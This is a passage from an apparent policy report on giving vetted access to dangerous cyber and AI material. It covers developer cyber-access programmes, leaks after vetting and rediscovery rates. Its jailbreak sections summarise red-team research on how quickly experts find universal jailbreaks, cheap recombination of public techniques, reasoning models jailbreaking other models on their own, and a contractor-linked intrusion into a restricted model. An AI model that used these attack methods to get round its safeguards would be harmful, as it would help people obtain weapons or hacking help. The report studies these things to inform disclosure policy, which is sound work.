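The evidence required for Red Team Access depends on the applicant. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in the public CVE catalogue for finding a flaw. A smaller firm that has neither can instead show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and proof of recent work for a client. Anthropic asks for links that it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. The route for smaller firms does not depend on reputation, but a skilled individual working alone can get only Defense Access.

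OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added levels for people who offered further proof, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. It is now called Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels. Daybreak Blue gives defenders a general model with looser safeguards, while Daybreak Red adds models trained for hacking work. In November, OpenAI added a newer model for hacking work, which it announced in *GPT‑6 Cyber*.

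In OpenAI's August test of advanced hacking requests, the specialised model then available through Red completed 95.0%, while the general model completed 2.0% with Blue access and 1.5% without it. For this kind of request, wrongly admitting someone to Blue would therefore matter much less than wrongly admitting them to Red.

OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, written before the Blue and Red levels, lists what the company considers: identity, risk, intended use, and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Members may not resell access or use it to serve their own customers. This rule addresses the weakness Hacking Team exposed, since a reseller's customers do not go through the original check. Anthropic allows some work for clients but requires separate approval for each service. In an approved managed service, the client receives only finished work that the member's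 staff have reviewed.

It is hard to tell how many people these programmes have admitted. In April, TestingCatalog reported that OpenAI was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Anthropic has given figures for Glasswing but apparently no total for its verification programme. Neither company seems to publish the share of applicants it refuses.

### What happens to refused applicants

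The October text of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives several reasons for refusal. Anthropic may be unable to confirm an organisation's identity, or may think that its main business is not defence. It also considers whether a government could force an organisation to share its access, and is more cautious with those that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Exploit brokers, by contrast, treat a government customer as a sign of respectability.

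An earlier version of the rules had a section on appeals, in which Anthropic wrote that it expected "to occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly". The current rules let refused applicants reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence, but describe no appeal to anyone outside the company. Applicants who qualify only for a lower level get that level while Anthropic considers the rest of their request. Approval is not automatic under OpenAI's Trusted Access rules, which also describe no appeal.

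Some decisions are quick. A researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) described being blocked by Claude in the morning and approved by Anthropic the same afternoon. One case is weak evidence of typical waiting times, and developers may be right to aim for fast decisions on a low-risk level of access.

### Identity, competence and intent

The programmes can try to establish who an applicant is, whether they can do the work, and whether they mean to do harm, but have much better evidence for the first two.

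| | Evidence the developers ask for | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Passport and live selfie, business registration, company email address | Whether someone else is using the account |
| Competence | Certifications, credited discoveries, past test reports | What the applicant will do with the skill |
| Intent | Description of the work, permission from a system's owner, legal promises | Whether the applicant is telling the truth, or will change their mind |

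Even confirming identity takes several checks. When the US government barred foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and had to suspend both models for everyone. Knowing which company holds an account also doesn't show which employee is using it. For its two higher levels, Anthropic relies on organisations to vet their own staff, and asks them to confirm that they carry out background checks and control the devices their staff use.

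Competence shows that an applicant could use the material well, but vetting that rewards it also favours skilled criminals, who can hold genuine certificates in breaking into computers. The executive who stole exploits from the American contractor Trenchant would have passed any reasonable test of identity and competence.

Credentials offer some indirect evidence about intent, because a firm with a name, an accreditation and several years of clients has a lot to lose if someone catches it misusing its access. Legal terms can add to that risk. OpenAI's trusted-access contract requires most customers to cover the company's costs if a third party wins damages over use that broke the terms. These measures discourage people who expect to be identified, but they are less useful against someone with a stolen identity or a government agency that doesn't fear a lawsuit.

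The developers learn more about members' intent after admitting them. By default, Anthropic requires members to let it keep records of their use so that it can look for signs of an attack. It can also narrow or withdraw access at any time. OpenAI monitors members too, and its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, states that the identity and use-case requirements "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". An organisation that sends someone a jailbreak prompt has no comparable way to monitor its use or take it back.

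### Why an accurate check still admits bad applicants

Suppose 10,000 people apply for access, 1% of them are malicious, and the check is right 95% of the time for both honest and malicious applicants. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a problem that any large programme has.

| | Applicants | Admitted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 9,900 | 9,405 | 495 |
| Malicious | 100 | 5 | 95 |

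Only about one in 1,900 of the people admitted is malicious. That might be acceptable for a hosted model, since the developer can monitor the five malicious users and cut them off. But one malicious recipient of a jailbreak prompt may be enough to put it on the internet. If the check's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of the 100 malicious applicants gets through is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99%. If the check stopped 99% of malicious applicants, that chance would still be about 63%.

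The results look worse for refusals than for admissions. Roughly five in six refused applicants are honest, because honest people make up almost the whole pool. Someone who took a refusal as a sign of bad intent would usually be wrong, which is a strong reason to let people reapply.

But reapplication also helps attackers. If a malicious applicant had an independent 5% chance of approval each time, five attempts would raise the chance of success to about 23%. Real attempts are not independent, because a reviewer may recognise a false document the second time, or the applicant may learn what was missing and forge it.

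The number of applicants matters as much as the accuracy of the check. With 200 applicants and the same 1% malicious, there would be two malicious applicants, and the chance of admitting at least one would fall to about 10%. Someone sharing a dangerous jailbreak could therefore greatly reduce this risk by inviting a small group instead of opening applications to everyone. The drawback is that organisers tend to invite people they already know.

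## Leaks after vetting

A recipient can pass every check and still let the material out later. Since 2012, vetted groups have lost control of finished hacking tools, details of software flaws and access to a restricted AI model. The evidence about who leaked is often weak. The harm a leak did is even harder to establish, because attackers sometimes had the same knowledge from other sources.

### Microsoft's early warnings

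The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) is the closest existing match to a scheme for sharing attack knowledge with vetted defenders. Since 2008, Microsoft has told selected security companies about flaws in its products before it releases patches, so they can prepare to detect attacks. Members usually get two weeks' notice, sign NDAs and promise not to take part in attacks, according to *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025). Red Hot Cyber (2025) put the number of members at about 100. Until 2025, all of them could receive proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates that an attack works.

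Outsiders know of one confirmed leak from MAPP and two suspected ones.

| Year | What members had received | What happened | Evidence of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Code demonstrating a flaw in Windows' remote desktop feature | The code appeared on a Chinese website within days of the patch | Strong: Microsoft named the member responsible |
| 2021 | Code demonstrating flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email server | A wave of attacks began five days after the notice and two days before the patch | Circumstantial: some attack tools resembled the code |
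| 2025 | Details of flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software | Attacks began on the day of the last notice, a day before the patch | Circumstantial: mainly the timing |

In the 2012 case, Luigi Auriemma, who had found the flaw, recognised a piece of data in the posted code as his own work. The file also contained a label that looked like a Microsoft case number. These accidental marks narrowed the source to people who had handled the report. Microsoft expelled Hangzhou DPTech, a Chinese security company, for breaking its NDA. The damage was probably limited, because the patch was already out and the posted code could crash a computer but not take it over.

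The Wall Street Journal reported the suspected leak in March 2021, while Microsoft was investigating. A leak would explain why the attackers' tools resembled the code that Microsoft had sent to MAPP members on 23 February. But other hackers had been exploiting the Exchange flaws since January, before MAPP members knew about them. Microsoft did not publicly name a culprit.

### The SharePoint attacks of 2025

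A researcher first demonstrated the SharePoint flaw at a hacking contest in May 2025. Microsoft notified MAPP members on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, the Trend Micro programme that ran the contest. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* reports that Childs thought "the likeliest scenario" was that someone in MAPP had used the notices to create the exploits. Microsoft said the attacks began as early as 7 July and blamed three groups based in China. It investigated a possible leak but declined to name any company.

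Childs's explanation is plausible but remains an inference. Members had the details for two weeks, roughly the last quarter of the time between the contest and the patch. Attackers who had learned of the flaw in some other way could easily have started during the same two weeks. ProPublica reported in August 2025 that Microsoft engineers in China had been maintaining SharePoint, which makes them another possible source, but it did not establish that they had any part in the attacks.

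Eye Security, the company that first identified the attacks, counted more than 400 compromised systems in government agencies, companies and schools. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) describes one group using the flaws to install ransomware. A leak could explain only part of this damage. Microsoft's patches of 8 July were incomplete, and it did not finish the fixes until 21 July, after mass attacks had begun. Even without a leak, attackers would have had almost two weeks to study the incomplete public patches.

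In August, Microsoft stopped sending proof-of-concept code to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China. Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here* reports that these members now receive "a more general written description" at the same time as the patch, so they have lost their advance notice as well as the code. About a dozen Chinese companies were members, and the people who use their products may wait longer for protection.

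The change was a reasonable response to an unsolved leak. Microsoft would need evidence against a company to expel it, but it can reduce what a whole group receives on the grounds that the group carries more risk. The drawback is that an honest Chinese member cannot win back access by behaving well.

The Chinese regulation behind the change, which took effect in September 2021, gives makers of network products two days to report flaws in their own products to the industry ministry. As written, it does not clearly oblige a Chinese antivirus company to hand over a notice about Microsoft's products. But a company that depends on the government for licences and contracts may find it hard to refuse an informal request, and its NDA with Microsoft would offer little protection.

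### PHP2Shell

A larger embargo broke in October 2026, on two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. Under the right conditions, the flaws let a stranger run code on a web server. Researchers at the security firm Calif found them in August through an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to the company's restricted cybersecurity models (Krazit, 2026, *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled*).

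Many companies had to know about the vulnerabilities in advance. PHP Foundation engineer Volker Dusch told Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, that a PHP fix takes longer than a browser update to reach users. Software distributors and hosting companies have to prepare their own versions first. A board member of the foundation, quoted in Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, said that close to 100 vendors joined the embargo.

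According to Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, the team opened its advisory on one of the flaws on 27 August, and the matter stayed secret for 54 days, until 20 October. Several people then leaked it within a day. Someone posted the news on the forum Hacker News, and screenshots spread after the post came down. A picture of an attack tool called PHP2Shell and a short video also leaked. The security company watchTowr then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real, though it acknowledged that everyone was supposed to wait until Thursday. The PHP team brought the release forward to Wednesday 21 October.

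The forum user later apologised. In Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*, the user says they wanted to alert other people who maintain PHP servers, and that their contact had told them there was no embargo. Whoever first passed on the news may have known about the embargo, but an NDA binds only the people who signed it, and the warning to keep quiet had been lost by the time the news reached the forum.

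Chainguard, which sells secure versions of open-source software, deliberately broke the embargo by releasing fixed copies of PHP more than six hours before the agreed time. This protected anyone who installed them, but attackers could also compare the fixed copies with the old ones to find the flaw. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, wrote that other vendors had confirmed real attacks and that disclosure guidelines allow early release in that case. Nils Adermann of the PHP Foundation replied that the vendors had seen only people probing for the flaw. Barnes sides with Adermann, because someone is always probing, and no embargo would last if probing were enough to end it. The group might have avoided the dispute by agreeing in advance who would judge reports of attacks.

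Lorenc's account also suggests that a leak with very little detail can be enough to find a flaw. On 16 October, one of the original researchers told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. That night, before it had the details, Chainguard found the same issue using its own tools and a leading AI model with a basic prompt. Knowing that a flaw existed was enough for a skilled team with a good model, yet most schemes would treat this lowest level of detail as safe to share.

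The attacks are hard to blame on the leak. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit PHP four days before the patches, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), so someone may have known of a flaw before the news got out. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the start of mass activity to shortly after the patches. A week after the release, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls. The patches would have helped attackers find the flaws, so much of this could have happened even without the leak.

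The leak did cause confusion. People who had heard the rumours knew that the danger was severe but were often wrong about how to reduce it. The most widely repeated advice was to change a setting that helped with only one of the two flaws, and none of the write-ups Daubois read mentioned the official advisory's main stopgap for the other. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

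### Peter Williams and the Trenchant exploits

The best-documented leak came from Peter Williams, the general manager of Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris that develops exploits for the US government and its close allies. From about 2022 to 2025, he used his access to the company's secure network to steal at least eight exploit components, which he sold to a Russian broker. Press reports have identified the broker as Operation Zero.

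The sales were structured like ordinary business deals. The Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* describes several written contracts, each with a price for the components and further payments for technical support. The broker was therefore buying Williams's continuing help as well as the code. In February 2026, a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, cryptocurrency, a house and luxury goods, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

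Williams pleaded guilty to the theft, but the evidence of what the buyers did with the exploits is much weaker. The $35 million loss he admitted was his employer's, and prosecutors said only that hackers had "likely" used the exploits against numerous victims.

The thefts lasted about three years, perhaps partly because Williams was senior enough to influence the search for the culprit. TechCrunch reported in late 2025 that he had been in charge of Trenchant's internal investigation into a leak. Logging access to dangerous material does little good if the thief can decide how the logs are interpreted. For a collection of jailbreaks, someone outside the management chain should review who opened what, including access by the people who run the collection.

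### Coruna

Google traced the path of another set of exploits through three users but could not explain how they passed it on. Coruna is a kit for breaking into iPhones, with 23 exploits that work in combination. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes where it turned up during 2025:

1. In February, a customer of a surveillance company used parts of it against carefully chosen targets.

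2. In the summer, a suspected Russian espionage group planted it on Ukrainian websites, where it attacked selected iPhone users.

3. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on a large number of fake financial websites. Their version searched phones for cryptocurrency wallets and bank details, and attacked visitors wherever they were.

Each group was less selective than the one before. The kit came with extensive notes in English, which probably made it easier for new owners to use. Google suspects there is an active market in "second hand" zero-day exploits, but says it is unclear how the kit passed from one group to the next.

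Press reports connect Coruna to Williams's employer. *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (Schneier, 2026) relays TechCrunch's report that two anonymous former L3Harris employees said Trenchant had developed at least part of the kit. A co-founder of the phone security company iVerify told Wired that the code resembled tools that others had publicly attributed to the US government. The evidence does not establish that Williams sold Coruna to the Russians. Neither of the Justice Department's announcements mentions the kit, and Pixel Envy's *TechCrunch* notes that it remains unclear how it leaked. The first known user was a surveillance company's customer, so a sale by Williams to the Russian broker would not fully explain how the kit spread.

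The newest flaw that Google found in the February attack was one Apple had fixed more than a year earlier. The kit did not work on phones with the latest software, so the later victims were mostly people who had not updated.

### The intrusion into Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a handful of people from a private online forum gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted hacking model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person familiar with the matter and on documents it had seen.

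One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026), so the group did not need to deceive Anthropic's vetters. The group used that person's access and guessed the model's location from information that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training company. According to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*, the guess was a web address that followed Anthropic's usual naming pattern.

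The group kept its access for about two weeks before the story came out. It reportedly built simple websites and did not attempt any cyberattacks, so there is no known harm. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems, and told Bloomberg it had no evidence that the incident had affected Anthropic's own systems. David Lindner, a security executive interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, concluded that China must already have gained access. He was guessing, but a skilled intelligence service could probably do what a few hobbyists had done.

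Lindner's better argument was that Anthropic had approved only a few dozen organisations, but thousands of people inside them probably had access, and a leak became more likely "the more they add to this elite group". Counting only organisations therefore underestimates how many people could leak the information. Contractors are easy to miss because they may never appear on the list of approved recipients.

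Anthropic could at least cut the group off once it knew, whereas it could not have recalled a leaked prompt.

### Cracked copies of Cobalt Strike

Security teams use Cobalt Strike, a commercial program, to practise attacks on their own networks. Its maker, Fortra, vets buyers, but criminals have cracked one version after another and used the copies for years. In April 2023, Microsoft linked ransomware families that used cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries.

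The campaign against these copies is one of the few clean-ups whose effect has been measured. In March 2023, an American court allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a security group for the health sector, to cut off servers running the copies. In June 2024, police led by Britain's National Crime Agency reported 690 internet addresses to service providers, who took down 593 of them within a week. Fortra reported in March 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies it saw in use had fallen by 80% in two years.

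The 80% fall in illegal copies is encouraging, but the figure comes from the company with the most to gain from good news, and it counts only copies that investigators could find. Some attackers had also switched to similar tools such as Sliver and Brute Ratel, so attacks did not necessarily fall by as much. The campaign reduced use of the leaked tool but did not recover the copies.

Investigators could find the copies because Cobalt Strike needs a server that communicates with the hacked computers. A jailbreak prompt needs no such server, but anyone who uses it on a hosted model has to send it to the developer. The developer can search its traffic for the leaked text and block it or suspend the accounts that sent it. But an attacker can reword the prompt or switch to an open-weight model, much as criminals switched to Sliver.

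### Secrets that held

A list of leaks gives a misleading impression of how often vetting fails, because secrets that are kept rarely make the news. By July 2025, Microsoft had sent MAPP notices for almost 17 years, or roughly 200 monthly rounds, with one confirmed leak and two suspected ones. Other leaks may have gone unnoticed.

The best counterexample in biology is the Paraphrase Project, which had no reported leak in the two years or so before its researchers published the weakness in DNA screening. They had some advantages over the PHP team, since fewer people took part, they did not have to ship the fix to most of the world's websites, and no participant had an obvious commercial reason to act before the others.

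Two famous embargoes on security flaws lasted for months but ended earlier than planned. In 2008, Dan Kaminsky found a fundamental flaw in the system that translates website names into internet addresses. He and a group of engineers kept it secret until the main vendors released patches together on 8 July. Kaminsky asked other researchers to hold off for another month, but the details leaked after 13 days. In June 2017, Google told chipmakers about Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws that affected most modern processors. The companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018 but had to do so on 3 January, after outsiders noticed unusual changes to Linux and began to guess the cause.

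Similarly, the PHP embargo held for almost eight weeks and broke two days before the planned release. The last days of an embargo may be the riskiest because more people need to know and their preparations are easier to notice. That is a good reason to notify the people who write the fix first, and those who only distribute it shortly before release.

### Matching the remedy to the leak

A measure that prevents one kind of leak may not prevent another. An NDA can deter a company that hopes to stay in a programme, but it is unlikely to deter an employee selling secrets for millions, who has already accepted a much greater risk than breaking an NDA.

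| Source of the leak | Example | What would help most | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insider | Williams | Fewer people with full access, and independent review of the logs | Slower work, and someone must still have access |
| A partner organisation | DPTech | Traceable copies, less detail and shorter embargoes | Partners have less time and information to prepare defences |
| A government order | Suspected in the SharePoint case, but not proved | Less detail, or notice only when the fix is ready | Honest companies and their customers lose protection |
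| An outsider who copies the material | Criminals who cracked Cobalt Strike | Keeping it on a hosted system, and cutting off users afterwards | Recipients cannot study or adapt it freely |

Traceable copies could work better for jailbreaks than they have for software flaws. An organisation could give each recipient a slightly different wording of the same prompt and tell the developer who received which. If an unknown account then submitted one of these wordings, the developer would quickly learn of the leak and whose copy to investigate first. The method would fail if the recipient rewrote the prompt or used it only on an open-weight model. It could also implicate an innocent recipient whose computer had been hacked, so a match should lead to an investigation before anyone blames the recipient.

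Tracing helps less when a government compels a company to report. The organisation might learn which company had passed on the material, but the government would still have it, and the company may have had no legal choice. Limiting the detail companies receive is more reliable. This works for recipients who only need to recognise an attack, since they can often use a general description or a detection tool, but less well for developers, who may need actual examples to retrain a classifier.

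Shorter embargoes help against every kind of leak, but only if the fix is ready. The fix for the first PHP flaw changed 390 files and took more than three weeks to get from the first proposed version to the final one. An earlier release might have been incomplete, like Microsoft's patch for SharePoint.

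## How long a withheld attack stays secret, and what publication does to attacks

Attackers can find a withheld attack on their own, without a leak. Security researchers call this rediscovery, and vetting the recipients does not prevent it. Secrecy gives the developer plenty of time to fix the problem if attackers would need years to find the attack, but if they would need only a week, it achieves little and may let the developer put off the fix. Researchers have measured rediscovery for software flaws, but the evidence on jailbreaks is indirect.

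### How often two people find the same software flaw

Whether anyone should look for flaws depends partly on how likely others are to rediscover them, because finding and publishing a flaw that would otherwise have stayed hidden can leave users less safe. Eric Rescorla argued in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* that finding and patching flaws did little good in the long run. Andy Ozment responded in 2005 by counting the flaws that Microsoft had credited to more than one finder, and arrived at a rediscovery rate of just under 8%. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) recounts this exchange and is one of two studies from that year that tried to measure the rate properly.

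The other study is *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and others at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It covers 207 exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016, that belonged to a private research group Ablon treats as a stand-in for a government agency. The researchers divided the 14 years into equal intervals. At the end of each, they calculated the share of the group's flaws that had become public because someone else had found them, then removed those flaws before the next interval. The median share was 5.7% for one-year intervals and 0.87% for 90-day intervals. Over the whole 14 years, the share was 40%. The flaws stayed out of public view for 6.9 years on average, but a quarter did so for less than about 18 months.

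Herr and his co-authors instead used public records of 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in four open-source products. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties reported it before it became public.

| Software | Flaws | Flaws reported by more than one party | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
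| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

In both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. After three months, the rediscovery rate for Android was 20.2%, more than twenty times RAND's figure for a similar period.

Part of the gap comes from whose discoveries each study compared. Herr and colleagues counted any two people who reported the same flaw, and these people were often searching the same popular product, sometimes with the same tools and for the same bounty. RAND measured how often the public found a flaw that a skilled private group already had. Such a group keeps flaws that are useful for breaking into computers, and these may be harder to find than the average bug. Data from the bounty company Bugcrowd fit this explanation, since 16.9% of the most severe flaws reported to it were duplicates, compared with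 28.1% in the next tier down.

Both rates are probably too low, because each study could miss rediscoveries. RAND could count only flaws that became public, so it would have missed a foreign intelligence agency that found the same flaw and kept quiet. Ablon acknowledges that comparing several private collections would have been better. Herr and his co-authors could not count a second discovery that nobody reported or recorded. For example, OpenSSL's records credit only one finder of Heartbleed, a serious flaw that became public in 2014, although two teams found it within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for years. The first version of the Harvard study also overcounted some rediscoveries, because it included repeat reports from Google's automatic testing system. Removing such mistakes lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points.

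In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, an exploit seller put the average time an exploit stays secret closer to one year, with a range from a month to three years. This does not necessarily contradict RAND's longer estimate, because an exploit on the market can be exposed when a customer uses it carelessly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal* explains that careless use is likely because a buyer who suspects that others hold the same exploit has a reason to use it before they expose it.

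Ablon points out that a low rate of rediscovery may mean either that flaws are hard to find or that there are so many that two searchers rarely find the same one. If flaws are hard to find, keeping one secret denies it to attackers. If there are many, the secret may last for years without protecting anyone, because attackers will use a different flaw.

### How long experts take to find a jailbreak

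There appears to be no published rediscovery rate for jailbreaks. Such a rate would be less informative than it is for software, because someone who wants forbidden help from a model can use any jailbreak that works, not only the one a researcher is withholding. The time a capable person takes to find any working jailbreak is a more useful measure.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. On the first, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that unlocked help with biological misuse. Getting the same help from the second took more than seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak. The institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

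The seven-hour figure applies to one of the most heavily defended subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute, gave jailbreak times of about five hours for biology and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

More recent tests have concerned hacking. The jailbreak that the institute found in GPT-5.5 within six hours worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but The Decoder reported that the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. According to Penligent, a security company that summarised OpenAI's account, the institute also found universal hacking jailbreaks in every round of testing GPT-5.6 before release, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked those attacks, but the institute expected further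 testing to find similar ones.

These figures measure hours of expert work, not the number of days before a criminal would find something comparable. The UK AI Security Institute thinks a novice would take far longer than its own staff. But seven hours is a single working day, and nobody knows how many people with similar skills are trying.

### How cheaply attackers can combine public techniques

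Breaking some models takes hardly any expertise. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested four models for FAR.AI, the safety non-profit that Gleave runs (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Barton-Cooper and Gleave were evidently summarising these results when they referred to "tens to hundreds" of universal jailbreaks.

The researchers collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. A program generated 1,000 random combinations of them, and one experienced tester chose another 500. The researchers screened each combination on a few harmful requests, then tried those that passed on 72 requests in each of five fields: biology, chemistry, explosives, radiological and nuclear weapons, and hacking. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it got a usable answer to at least 75% of the requests in any one field. The estimate that no jailbreak of the two strongest models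 would cost less than $14,000 comes from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | At least $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | At least $14,000 |

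The 385 jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 exploit fewer than 385 separate weaknesses. The expert's combinations mostly worked better against weak points that the random ones had already exposed, so one good fix might block many of the jailbreaks. The cost estimates assume that the attacker has tools like FAR.AI's, and the researchers did not check whether the models' answers were accurate. But their automatic grading missed nearly a quarter of the successful jailbreaks in a sample that people had checked, so the counts may be too low.

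Developers can quickly make models harder to jailbreak in one field without doing so in others. The expert's combinations included ten universal biology jailbreaks of Grok 4.3 but none of its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more.

Timm and colleagues rarely used public prompts word for word, because they expected developers to have blocked the widely circulated ones. Instead, they kept the underlying idea and wrote a new version. A published prompt may therefore stop working on a hosted model fairly soon, but people can keep using a published method to write new prompts. Withholding the prompt while describing the method does little to stop people who can adapt it, though it does protect against those who can only copy.

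FAR.AI uses a simple form of vetted access for these results. It published a redacted report and offers the full version to government bodies, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers, who must give their name, organisation and intended use. For Grok 4.5, this probably delays attackers very little, since someone with similar tools could find a working combination for the price of a restaurant meal. Withholding a jailbreak of Fable 5 would be much more worthwhile.

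FAR.AI tried a fixed set of common techniques on GPT-5.6, deliberately leaving out attacks that adapt to the model's answers, and found no universal jailbreak. The British institute's specialists developed their own attacks and found a universal jailbreak in every round. The safeguards seem to have stopped people recombining public tricks but not determined experts, which is the situation where withholding an expert's jailbreak is most useful.

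### Models that find jailbreaks

That gap between experts and everyone else will narrow if attackers can leave the search to an AI model. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four reasoning models general instructions and let them converse with nine target models without further supervision. The attacking models tried to get the targets to answer 70 harmful requests in seven sensitive areas.

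The overall success rate was 97.14%, which is exactly 68 out of 70, so it probably means that at least one pairing of attacker and target succeeded on almost every request. It is not the chance that any given attempt succeeds. For secrecy, it matters more that the person starting the attack needed no particular skill. Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that jailbreaking has become cheap and open to non-experts.

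Better-defended models have since resisted more attacks, though not all. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) describes an automated campaign against three Anthropic models, using 7,826 harmful requests and hundreds of thousands of attempts. Five models from different companies judged the answers, and an attempt counted as a success only if at least four of them agreed. The strongest family of attacks succeeded on 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8, 5.0% to Fable 5 and 8.8% to Fable 5.1. All the attacks together produced 1,315 confirmed harmful answers from Opus 4.8, 620 from Fable 5 and 1,282 from Fable 5.1, with no human expert involved.

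This is compatible with FAR.AI's failure to find any universal jailbreak of Fable 5, since an attack that works on one request in twenty is far less reliable than one that works on three in four. But a person with a single question may not need a universal jailbreak. If an attacking model can keep trying different approaches to that question, hiding a universal jailbreak protects the target model only against people who want answers to many questions, or who want them reliably.

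Developers can automate the search too. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time looking for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, according to Forkast. Very few attackers could afford that much, so a developer might find and block most of the jailbreaks that a cheap search would find. The British institute's results suggest that the developer would still miss some that a specialist can find.

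### Who uses jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the armed group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons, design new explosive devices and plan attacks. Some former members said they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons. Russian cybercriminals have also used jailbreaks.

These reports show that there is demand, but not whether the people involved discovered their own jailbreaks, copied them from social media or bought them, which is what matters most for a policy on disclosure. Withholding new jailbreaks would have made their work harder if they relied on copying, but withholding any single prompt would have made little difference if they had learned a general skill and applied it to whichever model was weakest. A group that runs training in jailbreaking seems closer to the second case, though it presumably got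 its teaching material from other sources.

It is also hard to tell how much the jailbreaks helped. Someone planning an attack may ask a chatbot for information they could have looked up, and the reports do not compare what the chatbots provided with what was available elsewhere.

### What publication does to attacks on software

Publishing a software flaw informs attackers but also pressures the maker to fix it. Economists and computer scientists have measured both effects for ordinary software.

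*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) estimates how making a flaw public changes the chance that the vendor will patch it. The researchers combined records from the coordination centre CERT/CC with records from SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws. At any given moment, a company that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to release one if the flaw was public. Companies also patched severe flaws faster. This was not an experiment, and people may be more inclined to publish flaws that are already getting attention, which would exaggerate the effect. But the estimated effect is large enough that some exaggeration would not eliminate it.

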